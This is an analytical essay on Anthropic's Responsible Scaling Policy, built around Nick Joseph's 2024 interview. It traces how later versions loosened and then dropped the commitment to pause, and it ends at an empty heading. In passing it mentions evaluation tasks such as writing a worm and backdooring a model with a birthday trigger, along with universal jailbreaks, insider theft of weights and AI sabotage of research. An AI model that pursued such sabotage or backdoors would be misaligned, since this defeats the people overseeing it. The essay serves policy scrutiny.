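# Would an AI company really pause? Nick Joseph's defence of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

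## What Anthropic promised in 2023 and why it might mean pausing

Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude language models, was founded in December 2020 by former employees of OpenAI. In September 2023 it adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. In AI, "scaling" means making models more capable, chiefly by training them with more computing power. Anthropic promised in the policy that if it became able to build a model before it had the precautions that model called for, it would stop and wait. It dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

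On 30 May 2024 Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast asked Nick Joseph whether Anthropic would really do this if it meant losing money and falling behind. The podcast released the interview that August. Joseph was a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training. He ran pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text, and which by his estimate had often used about 99% of the computing power. A halt to training would have fallen on his own team of more than forty people. He had not written the policy, though, and he began with a disclaimer that it was "not my direct role" and that colleagues knew the details better. That makes him a good witness on whether staff would obey the RSP and a weaker one on its wording, for which the original text is the better guide. (Wiblin dated the policy to October 2023. It took effect on 19 September.)

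### The safety levels

Anthropic (2023) limited version 1.0 of the RSP to catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model had to cause the event directly, and the event had to be one that would not have happened without it. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A chess program belongs at ASL-1 and needs no precautions. Anthropic put Claude 2 and other leading models of the day at ASL-2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but gave little practical help beyond what a search engine would.

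Anthropic classed a model as ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The classification depended on the model's underlying abilities, even if it normally refused harmful requests, because someone who stole its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, could cheaply train it to stop refusing. A model therefore qualified if extra work costing less than 1% of its original training cost would bring out the dangerous ability.

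Each level set precautions for possessing a model and for using it. Possessing an ASL-3 model mainly required enough security that criminals and other non-state hackers were "unlikely" to be able to steal the weights, and that states could not do so "without significant expense". Using one required, among other things, that world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each dangerous topic trying to get help with causing a catastrophe from the finished system, and fail. Anthropic expected these requirements to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

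The company left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model. It compared the process to building an aeroplane while flying it.

### Red lines, yellow lines and the buffer

Joseph explained the tests with two terms that do not appear in version 1.0, which uses "thresholds" and "warning signs". A red-line capability is one dangerous enough that no one should train a model to have it until the precautions are in place. A yellow-line evaluation is an easier test, meant to come up positive well before a model has a red-line capability. The term "red-line capability" comes from Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published ten days before the interview.

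For self-copying, the policy listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. One was to write a worm that spreads to almost unprotected machines. Another was to tamper with a freely available language model so that it insulted anyone who asked its birthday but otherwise behaved normally. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it reached the warning threshold if it passed half the tasks. For biological weapons, Joseph described multiple-choice questions and trials that compared people using Claude with people using a search engine.

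Anthropic promised to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts any improvement in training methods as if it were extra computing power. The safety buffer between the yellow line and the red line was to be a sixfold rise in effective compute.

The two numbers leave less room than they may seem to. Put the yellow line at 1 unit of effective compute, which puts the red line at 6. A model tested at just under 1 raises no alarm, and by the compute rule Anthropic need not test it again until it has grown fourfold, to just under 4. What remains is

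6 ÷ 4 = 1.5.

The model can grow by only another half before it reaches the red line. That margin has to cover any training that continues during testing, which the policy allowed. It also has to cover weak elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything a model can do. If an incomplete test makes a model at 1.5 look like a model at 1, fourfold growth takes it to 6, the red line, just as the next test falls due. The three-monthly tests would help with a slow training run but do little for a fast one.

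Wiblin relayed a complaint from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that the gap between four and six was too small. Joseph called it a judgement call and said that Anthropic did not really know how much effective compute separated its yellow lines from its red ones. In an October 2024 entry in the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) conceded that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish a sixfold buffer, and that existing techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The 1.5 ratio between six and four therefore comes from the policy's design, and nobody had measured it.

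### What would stop

In the central sentence of version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that following the scheme of levels implies that "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outruns its ability to meet the matching precautions. It used milder wording in the announcement it published the same day, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" (Anthropic 2023). But in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement written in response to the British government, it called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

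"Pause" covers three different kinds of restraint here, and they cost a company very different amounts.

- A training pause means not training a model any further. Under version 1.0 the trigger was missing security, because a dangerous model is a hazard as soon as a thief can take it.
- A release pause means keeping a model from the public. The trigger was a failure to meet the deployment precautions, for instance because the experts did manage to extract dangerous help.
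- An internal-use limit restricts what the company's own staff may do with a model. Version 1.0 was thin on this. The deployment precautions formally covered internal use, but the specific demands were mostly for automated monitoring and for logs going back at least 30 days. Joseph expected stricter limits, such as walling off who could reach a model, to come in mostly at higher levels.

A company that delays a release loses sales, but its researchers can keep working with the model and its next one can stay on schedule. If the company pauses training, it eventually loses its place among the leading developers. Wiblin's hardest questions were about losing that place.

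Version 1.0 said what Anthropic would do if a model crossed a yellow line during training. If the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would apply it and continue training. If not, it would pause training and check whether this was a false alarm. If it was, the company would write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. Otherwise, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security in place, however long that took. If the model had already passed the red line, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and its chief executive and head of security would help decide whether to delete them.

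So Anthropic could end a training pause either by building the precautions or by concluding that the test had been too sensitive. That conclusion might be justified, since the tests were new and crude, but commercial pressure would probably influence it too, because Anthropic made the judgement itself.

Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause", and customers would have kept the models they already had. That would have protected existing revenue for a while, but customers could still have left for a rival's newer model.

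### Who could change the rules

Anthropic's board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company had to publish any change before acting on it. The policy's wording gave the Trust no veto. The Trust is five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors. In the interview, Joseph corrected Wiblin's suggestion that the Trust itself decided what the RSP should be, explaining that the Trust elects directors and the directors decide.

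The Trust's influence over the board was also still small. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic on the Trust's design as outside lawyers, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three. The day before Wiblin and Joseph spoke, Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed the software executive Jay Kreps to the board. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* lists three other directors, the founders Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, who together could have outvoted him. The Trust's appointees became a majority only in 2026, when Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Even so, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change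 the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Version 1.0 also had a competitor clause, which let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions because of what another developer was doing. Anthropic could "envisage a substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency", and its example was a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, where AI would itself help in the defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible. Losing customers to OpenAI would not qualify. A footnote added that Anthropic could not move a model to a lower safety level on the ground that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because that would invite a "race to the bottom". Wiblin read the clause more broadly than its text allows, as permission to go ahead with something dangerous if a less careful competitor was far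 enough in front.

Joseph did not correct Wiblin's reading. He described the clause as a last resort for "some sort of AGI endgame race" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks), a looser condition than a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Still, the clause was probably never the most likely way out of the commitment, because the board could rewrite the policy through the ordinary procedure without any emergency. Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, but the text did not require this.

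### Wiblin's scenario

Wiblin's main challenge concerned ASL-4, which Anthropic had not yet defined. The best state-backed hackers in Russia or China would have reason to steal a very capable model, and ASL-3 security was not meant to stop them if they were willing to spend enough. In its early sketch of ASL-4, Anthropic guessed that theft should be "prohibitively costly for state-level actors", even with help from a significant number of its own employees and from the model itself, and said this would probably take new research and years of planning. The sketch was not binding in 2023, but Anthropic had promised to turn it into a real standard before training an ASL-3 model, so it would eventually have to meet some version of this requirement.

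Nobody knew how to meet it, especially for a model that must be connected to the internet to be useful. Wiblin doubted that one company could solve a computer security problem that nobody else had solved in decades. His doubt has held up well so far. When Anthropic (2026) explained why it had rewritten the policy, it quoted a report from the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

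Suppose the tests come up positive. Computer security has improved, but not enough, so the RSP requires Anthropic to keep the model on a disconnected hard disk and train nothing more capable. Less careful rivals carry on, so the pause is unilateral. Anthropic complains to the government, which perhaps does nothing, and months or years go by. Wiblin thought the pressure to loosen the policy would by then be strong enough to prevail even over people who hated the idea. He asked Joseph whether Anthropic would have to "either take the risk or just be rendered irrelevant".

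## Joseph's reasons for expecting Anthropic to keep its word, and the critics' answers

Joseph answered that Anthropic should pause and put all its effort into safety and security work, with outside experts if they could help. If that was not enough, he said, it should warn governments and other companies that serious risks were imminent and that they should act too. He made an exception for false alarms, as the policy did. As for the money, he told 80,000 Hours that "people don't need to follow incentives", and pointed out that Wiblin could probably earn more doing something other than hosting a podcast.

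When Wiblin pressed him about a pause lasting years, Joseph said Anthropic would not require zero risk of itself. He said it might find an awkward arrangement short of a full stop, such as a model that only one person could use. But he accepted that training the model might be impossible, and that the company might then fail. He said companies can fail in many ways and the RSP "just adds on another risk".

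Most of this concerns what Anthropic should do, but Wiblin wanted to know what it would do. Joseph gives reasons for a prediction at various points in the rest of the interview, and some are stronger than others.

### Governance and staff

Joseph's main reason was that too many people would have to agree to a breach. The board had formally passed the policy. He expected the RSP team to refuse anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model, as would each person they appealed to up the chain. He said he would refuse if a superior told him to ignore the policy, and that his own team would refuse if he passed the order down. Another team checked that colleagues had run the evaluations properly. He could not picture anyone skipping the RSP for one model just because there was "a bunch of money on the table".

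This is a good argument against a quiet breach, because training a leading model takes many people, and any of them could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. It is weaker against an amendment, because staff who would never break a rule may accept a new one, especially if the leadership argues for it well and the board has voted. Joseph saw reputation as the protection against this, saying that people should lose trust in Anthropic if it changed the policy in a way that everyone thought silly and that added risk. When Wiblin asked on Twitter for people's biggest reservations, the most common was that the policy was not legally binding, so Anthropic could drop it when it mattered. One reply alleged that Anthropic had already broken less formal commitments not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Joseph explained the amendment procedure but did not address that allegation.

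Wiblin then raised the case of OpenAI, which had long said that its nonprofit board would hold it to its mission. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. Wiblin attributed the reversal to the views of staff, and perhaps of the public and investors too. The precedent is awkward for Joseph because he was relying on committed staff, who protect a rule only while they want it, and OpenAI's staff had helped to defeat the board.

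Joseph replied that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect directors and that the directors had real authority, though he agreed that culture mattered most. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, had been confident that the events at OpenAI could never happen at Anthropic, partly because even directors chosen by the Trust owe duties to stockholders. Those duties may reassure investors, but they also make the board less likely to enforce an expensive pause.

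Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discussed Israel's remarks in an early 2025 comment under the company's announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. He thought the legal claim was probably wrong. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In his view, they could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, as long as they had considered shareholders' interests through a reasonable process. But he had serious doubts about the Trust. It had appointed only one of the three directors it was entitled to appoint, and it had only three members left, none with technical expertise in AI.

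Greenblatt did not expect Anthropic to pause and wait until its safeguards were good enough. He had the impression that many employees had not thought the matter through and expected more caution from the company than was plausible, or even wise given its rivals. If Greenblatt was right, Joseph could be sincere and still predict Anthropic's behaviour poorly, because nobody at the company had yet faced the situation Joseph was describing. Claude 3 was the first model to go through the whole testing process, and Joseph was so sure it was harmless that part of him found the exercise "kind of silly".

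A company can also stretch the wording of its policy while still claiming to obey it. Wiblin read out some of the terms the RSP depended on, such as "unlikely", "significant expense" and "substantially increase", and asked who decides what they mean. Testers also decide how hard they try to elicit a dangerous ability from a model. Joseph called the criticism valid and said the policy relied heavily on good faith. His biggest reservation about the policy was weak elicitation, since a better researcher might always succeed where the last one failed.

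Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in Europe, had made the complaint about wording at length in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to meet a theoretical limit of one damaged core in 10,000 years. Campos wanted AI companies to set similar limits, such as a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity, and show that they were below them. He argued that without a figure, nobody can check whether a company has met its own requirements or whether those requirements are reasonable. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank IAPS, likewise asked Anthropic for risk thresholds that others could verify.

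Joseph liked probabilities for internal discussion but thought that publishing them would suggest knowledge Anthropic lacked. For example, it had no record of many attempts by governments to steal its weights from which to calculate a success rate. Wiblin added that an operator in bad faith could always claim the risk was under 1%. They were probably right that a number would not restrain a dishonest company, but it would make a later loosening easier to see. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one of its reasons for wanting explicit limits.

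Campos is a coauthor of that study, which applies his approach to the safety policies of twelve companies. The researchers scored each policy on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. Because the scores measure only written policies, they cannot show whether any company would keep its word.

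Joseph did not claim that internal checks were enough. He mentioned whistleblower protections and public criticism, and said that strict requirements would ultimately take regulation. He would also have been more comfortable with outside auditors, but there was no established profession that everyone trusted to certify, for example, that a model cannot copy itself across the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found few external assessments of whether companies complied with their own frameworks, and no standardised audits.

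He also told listeners to judge companies by their track records, and there is now some evidence on those. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the American government. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Anthropic was among the top six, which all scored at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies (Anthropic not among them) scored zero.

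A zero means that the researchers found no public proof. The companies had mostly not promised to publish any, and they have good reasons to keep quiet about security. None of the eight commitments required a company to stop training or withhold a profitable model, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a company would pause. The study does show how little outsiders could see of the security around model weights, and version 1.0 made a training pause depend on that security.

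### Tying safety to revenue

Joseph also argued that the RSP made Anthropic's revenue depend on its safety work. Once a model reached ASL-3, the company could not sell it until the safeguards worked. Safety staff therefore came under the same pressure as product staff, and their work was judged by whether it succeeded, not by how much money or effort went into it. He said that about once a week someone from a safety team asked him when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on when a model reached that level of capability. About 8% of the staff worked on security. Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop the idea of RSPs and was one of the Trust's first trustees, made a similar case in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He thought such policies made protective work more urgent, and made a pause more likely if that work could not be done quickly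 enough.

This is probably Joseph's best-supported argument, because he was describing something already happening that did not depend on anyone making a sacrifice. But it works only while the company is able to build the safeguards. A company that needs safeguards before it can sell a model can either build them or decide that the model does not need them. If the safeguards are merely expensive, the company has an incentive to build them early. In Wiblin's scenario nobody knows how to build them, so the same incentive would lead the company to make the test easier, narrow a definition or change the policy.

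The pressure can also distort the tests. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the RSP, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that it hardly mattered which dangerous abilities a company tested for, because they would tend to rise together. A commenter on the post objected that companies trying to pass a test would suppress the abilities it measured, which would weaken their link with other abilities. Joseph said that good elicitation needs a company's best researchers, and that Anthropic's capabilities teams had worked hard on it for Claude 3. This creates a related conflict of interest, because a positive result would stop those teams' next project. Joseph gave no sign that they had held back, but the arrangement depends on their not doing so.

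Hubinger explained that companies were willing to sign up because the strictest conditions would apply only to later, more powerful models, and companies give up possible future value more readily than value they already have. This helps explain how Anthropic could adopt a pause commitment in 2023. It is also a reason to doubt that the commitment would last, because by the time it applied, pausing would mean giving up value the company already had. Hubinger's plan was for governments to make the rules compulsory by then.

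### Setting an example

Joseph shared that hope. OpenAI had published a comparable policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had done so shortly before the interview. If several companies tried different versions and reported what happened, legislators could learn from the results. He said repeatedly that an RSP was no substitute for regulation, because only regulation could apply to companies without one. Hubinger thought voluntary commitments had historically been among the best ways to bring about regulation, because a government can see what to do once 80% of an industry has accepted a standard and the rest are "charging ahead recklessly".

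The norm did spread to other companies. Twelve had published frameworks by the end of 2025, and even Greenblatt thought Anthropic's had probably helped substantially to bring this about. Legislators also drew on the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues describe how companies can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a framework, and how California requires large developers to publish one and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it.

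The critics worried that a weak version would spread. Campos expected companies to promote it on the grounds that pausing was unrealistic. Policymakers would struggle to tell it from a strong one, and would like it because it seemed to offer safety without any loss of progress. There was some basis for this in how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the RSP on a podcast in October 2023. He contrasted it with two extremes, one of which was simply to stop building the technology. He said he had some sympathy with that position, but it "doesn't make much sense to me either". When a commenter worried that RSPs might look adequate to governments without being so, Hubinger replied that he shared the concern, and that the remedy was good policy and advocacy work.

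Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, answered the objection more fully in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company through her. He argued that legislators will treat the industry's standard as a minimum if there is strong political support for going further than companies want, and that if there is little support, an industry standard that includes conditional pauses is much better than none. He added that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. METR, the organisation that promoted the idea of RSPs, agreed. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) presents them as a first step and predicts that voluntary commitments will not adequately contain the risks.

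Hardly anyone in this debate thought voluntary policies were sufficient, but they disagreed about whether such policies would bring adequate laws closer. The results so far are mixed. The policies gave legislators something concrete to work from, but California penalises a company for breaking a document the company wrote, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They also found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. If each company treats the others' behaviour as the baseline, they can all loosen their policies together without any one of them appearing less careful than the rest.

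In early 2025 a reader returned to Hubinger's post and judged that voluntary RSPs were unlikely to make companies pause unilaterally, though RSPs enforced through international regulation might. The reader saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies in time, and noted that Anthropic still hadn't added requirements for ASL-4. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan. This is a fair defence of the post, but it helps Joseph less, because he needed the commitment to hold without government action.

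### Waiting for evidence

Joseph opposed calls for an immediate pause. He said AI products had obvious benefits, while the catastrophic risks were not obvious and probably not immediate, so most developers would refuse. He warned of an "adverse selection effect" in which only the most careful developers would stop, leaving the field to the less careful. He preferred a pause once a company could publish tests showing catastrophic abilities, describe the safeguards it had tried and show that they had failed. It could then recommend that everyone else stop until they had working safeguards.

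Karnofsky was much more pessimistic but reached a similar position. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at between 10% and 90% if advanced AI came relatively soon, and said that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause immediately. But he was unsure about partial pauses, because researchers might move to countries without restrictions, or worried people might leave the field while others raced ahead. He argued that a conditional pause could attract a wider coalition, because people who think dangerous AI is decades away can agree to stop if a test detects it, since they don't expect that to happen. Joseph made the same point about sceptics.

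Adverse selection remains a problem, however, even after tests come back positive. In Wiblin's scenario, Anthropic presents its evidence and pauses, but the other companies carry on. A careful company has then dropped out and careless ones have gained, as Joseph feared would happen with a premature pause. His argument about timing therefore supports a unilateral pause only if the evidence changes what rivals or governments do. Joseph was optimistic that it would. He said people were refusing to pause because they did not believe in the danger, and that once it was tangible, no company would want to cause a disaster and no government would want to have allowed one. Wiblin partly agreed, and mentioned "sleepwalk bias", the commentator Stefan Schubert's term for the assumption that people will go on ignoring a problem after it has become obvious.

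If the optimism proved wrong, Joseph's last resort was the competitor clause. Campos had attacked such provisions as "white knight" clauses, by which a company exempts itself on the grounds that it is more responsible than its rivals. He objected that every developer believes this of itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they must be at the frontier to make AI safe, and Meta and Mistral would say that they were preventing a concentration of power. He granted that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version. But Joseph's description of a high-stakes race in which it might be best "to proceed anyway" comes close to Wiblin's scenario, in which Anthropic would lose the most by pausing.

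Advocates of RSPs may not all have meant the same thing by the promise. A later commenter on Hubinger's post quoted Karnofsky as saying that a promise to pause regardless of what everyone else was doing "was never the intent." The commenter contrasted this with version 1.0, in which Anthropic had declined to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Karnofsky's remark is consistent with his 2023 essay, which was about building a consensus, but it is hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the policy Joseph was defending.

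### The cruxes

Much of the dispute is about whether a company can bind itself with a rule that it can amend. Anthropic had to publish changes in advance, which gave staff and outsiders a chance to object. This probably protects against a hurried decision to skip the rules for one valuable model, but it protects much less if the leadership sincerely concludes, over months, that the rule has become a mistake. Joseph had reason to trust his colleagues not to cheat, but in Wiblin's scenario people loosen the policy without cheating, reluctantly and through the proper channels.

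Even a company able to bind itself might be wrong to do so if a unilateral pause does not reduce risk. Sceptics can draw on Joseph's own defence of Anthropic against the charge of fuelling a race, in which he guessed that other companies would not slow down if Anthropic disappeared. If he is right, they would not slow down much for a paused Anthropic either, and the world would lose some of Anthropic's safety research and the example it sets. But a pause does prevent the theft or misuse of the model Anthropic would have built. This matters a great deal if Anthropic is well ahead and its model would be the most dangerous in existence, but far less if rivals already have equally capable models with weaker security.

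The most speculative part of Joseph's case is that evidence of danger would persuade others to act. The evidence would come from tests that he admitted were hard to get right, run by a company with a commercial interest in how its rivals responded. Anthropic allowed for false alarms in its own tests, and a competitor could dismiss any result it published as one. A clear demonstration of danger, or an accident, might overcome such doubts. But the yellow-line tests were meant to give warning before a model was clearly dangerous, so their results could be ambiguous and easier to dismiss.

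## How Anthropic rewrote the pause commitment between 2024 and 2026

Anthropic revised the RSP eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. It kept the promise to pause in the first three revisions, though it loosened some of the rules that could have triggered a pause. The fourth revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and no longer included the promise.

### Looser triggers and a wider exception

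Version 2.0 came in October 2024, less than five months after Wiblin and Joseph spoke. Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but changed how it decided when new safeguards were due. Early signs of self-copying no longer triggered ASL-3 precautions, only a "checkpoint" that required more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, that it no longer thought self-copying at that level justified ASL-3.

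Anthropic also dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold safety buffer. Instead, it had to argue that a model was far enough from each danger threshold, and reassess the model after every fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements made since pretraining, instead of the previous three. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is believable, and a fixed list of tests could easily miss a new danger. But deciding whether a model is "sufficiently far" from a threshold takes judgement, unlike checking whether it has passed half of five listed tasks.

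At the same time, Anthropic admitted some lapses under version 1.0. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This was the weakness Joseph worried about most. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had badly underestimated its models.

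The competitor clause, which version 1.0 had reserved for an extreme emergency, changed the most. Version 2.0 widened it, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could now lower its own safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would also have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. Wiblin had read the clause too broadly in May 2024, but the wider version made his reading about right by October.

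Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still opens by calling the RSP a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Its footnotes support only a weaker promise.

### Two requirements that changed before ASL-3

In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It partly did what the old promise required by adding a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, and by separating two degrees of automation in AI research. It first activated ASL-3 safeguards in May, for Claude Opus 4. But it never clearly defined the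 ASL-4 standards, as Williams and Freund point out, and version 3.0 dropped them.

A training pause depended on the other requirement, security against theft. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote in the security standard. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to any employee a state had compromised and any sophisticated insider acting for anyone else.

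Anthropic called the revision minor and gave two reasons. For weapons, it was worried about many people using an unguarded model, and thought a "universal jailbreak", a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated AI research, the danger was sabotage by the AI itself, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

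The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but the one about numbers is weaker, because a single employee who steals the weights can pass them to any number of people. The timing also matters, because if Anthropic could not have complied with the older wording, the amendment let it avoid choosing between pausing and breaking its policy. If it could have complied, the change made little practical difference.

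Anthropic did build the safeguards against misuse. It reports that the ASL-3 requirements led it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers (separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), and that it implemented the full standard at reasonable cost. This supports Joseph's argument that tying safety to revenue would get safeguards built. The higher levels called for safeguards that Anthropic did not know how to build, and it changed the policy for those levels.

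### What version 3.0 removed

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims, a requirement that version 3.0 removed.

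In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic removed the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, along with the system of rising safety levels. It still promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. It moved most of the more demanding requirements into a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone.

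Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its plans for itself differ most for AI that can automate research. It recommends that any developer of such a system make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal it and cause a catastrophe, and that no insider could misuse it, "up to and including the company's CEO". Nine months earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its own ASL-3 standard. Its plans for itself at this threshold are mainly tasks, such as researching better security, logging all its important development work, testing its models' behaviour and publishing the findings, and completing them all would not guarantee that a foreign government couldn't steal the model.

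### Reports and goals in place of a stopping rule

Anthropic added two kinds of public document. One, the Risk Report, is due every three to six months and covers all its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk. In it, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify that danger. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do next.

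Anthropic may now justify going ahead on the basis of marginal risk, by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Version 1.0 did not accept this argument as a reason to lower a model's safety level. If the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic must compare its safeguards with its rivals' and describe what it has done to alert the public and governments. Both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, which gives the Trust a veto it did not have before.

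Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review at any time and to approve the reviewers. In July, however, it replaced its promise to show the full reports to all employees with ordinary clearance with a promise that at least 200 would see them. It wanted to protect very sensitive information as the company grew. But Joseph had relied on employees to notice a bad decision and refuse to go along with it, and fewer of them can now see all the evidence.

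The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but explicitly does not treat as hard commitments. In its update of 19 October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met one goal more than two months early, because an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. It retired an alignment goal after doing some of the work less extensively than planned.

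The security goal is the most directly relevant to Wiblin's scenario, in which Anthropic has to keep a model on a disconnected disk. Anthropic had planned to work out by 15 May what it would need to operate under extreme security, including on isolated networks. It moved the date to 30 September to free people for more ordinary improvements, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two, when powerful AI might arrive. In October it said it had broadly achieved the goal. It had built a prototype and measured the loss of productivity, but had not focused on corresponding physical security. Outsiders could follow this progress in some detail through the Roadmap, which version 1.0 had not allowed. However, a missed Roadmap goal leads only to an explanation, whereas a missing security standard could stop training under version 1.0.

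### What Appendix A still promises

Version 3.0 contains two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it must also make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, until its own are at least as good. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

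Neither promise to delay covers Wiblin's scenario, in which less careful companies are close behind Anthropic. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and its competitors do not all have strong safety measures, so Appendix A does not require a delay. Both promises also apply only if Anthropic has good evidence about its rivals' secret work, so it need not delay when it is unsure. The remaining commitment to pause unilaterally therefore applies mainly when Anthropic could stop without losing its place at the front.

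Both promises also depend on what counts as highly capable, and Anthropic has revised that definition more than once. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model could qualify if AI had doubled the pace of progress compared with what people would have achieved without it. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and AI tools brought it back up to that rate, the result would meet the speed test in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4. Anthropic made the change because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace might stay steady. That is sensible as a forecast, but each narrowing also delays when Appendix A and compulsory outside review begin to apply.

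Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic still meant to pause in any other circumstances. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to do so, and the policy now states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Any company is free to pause, so this is a statement of intent. Anthropic later showed some restraint, for instance by delaying a model for six weeks in November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

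### The case for the change and the case against

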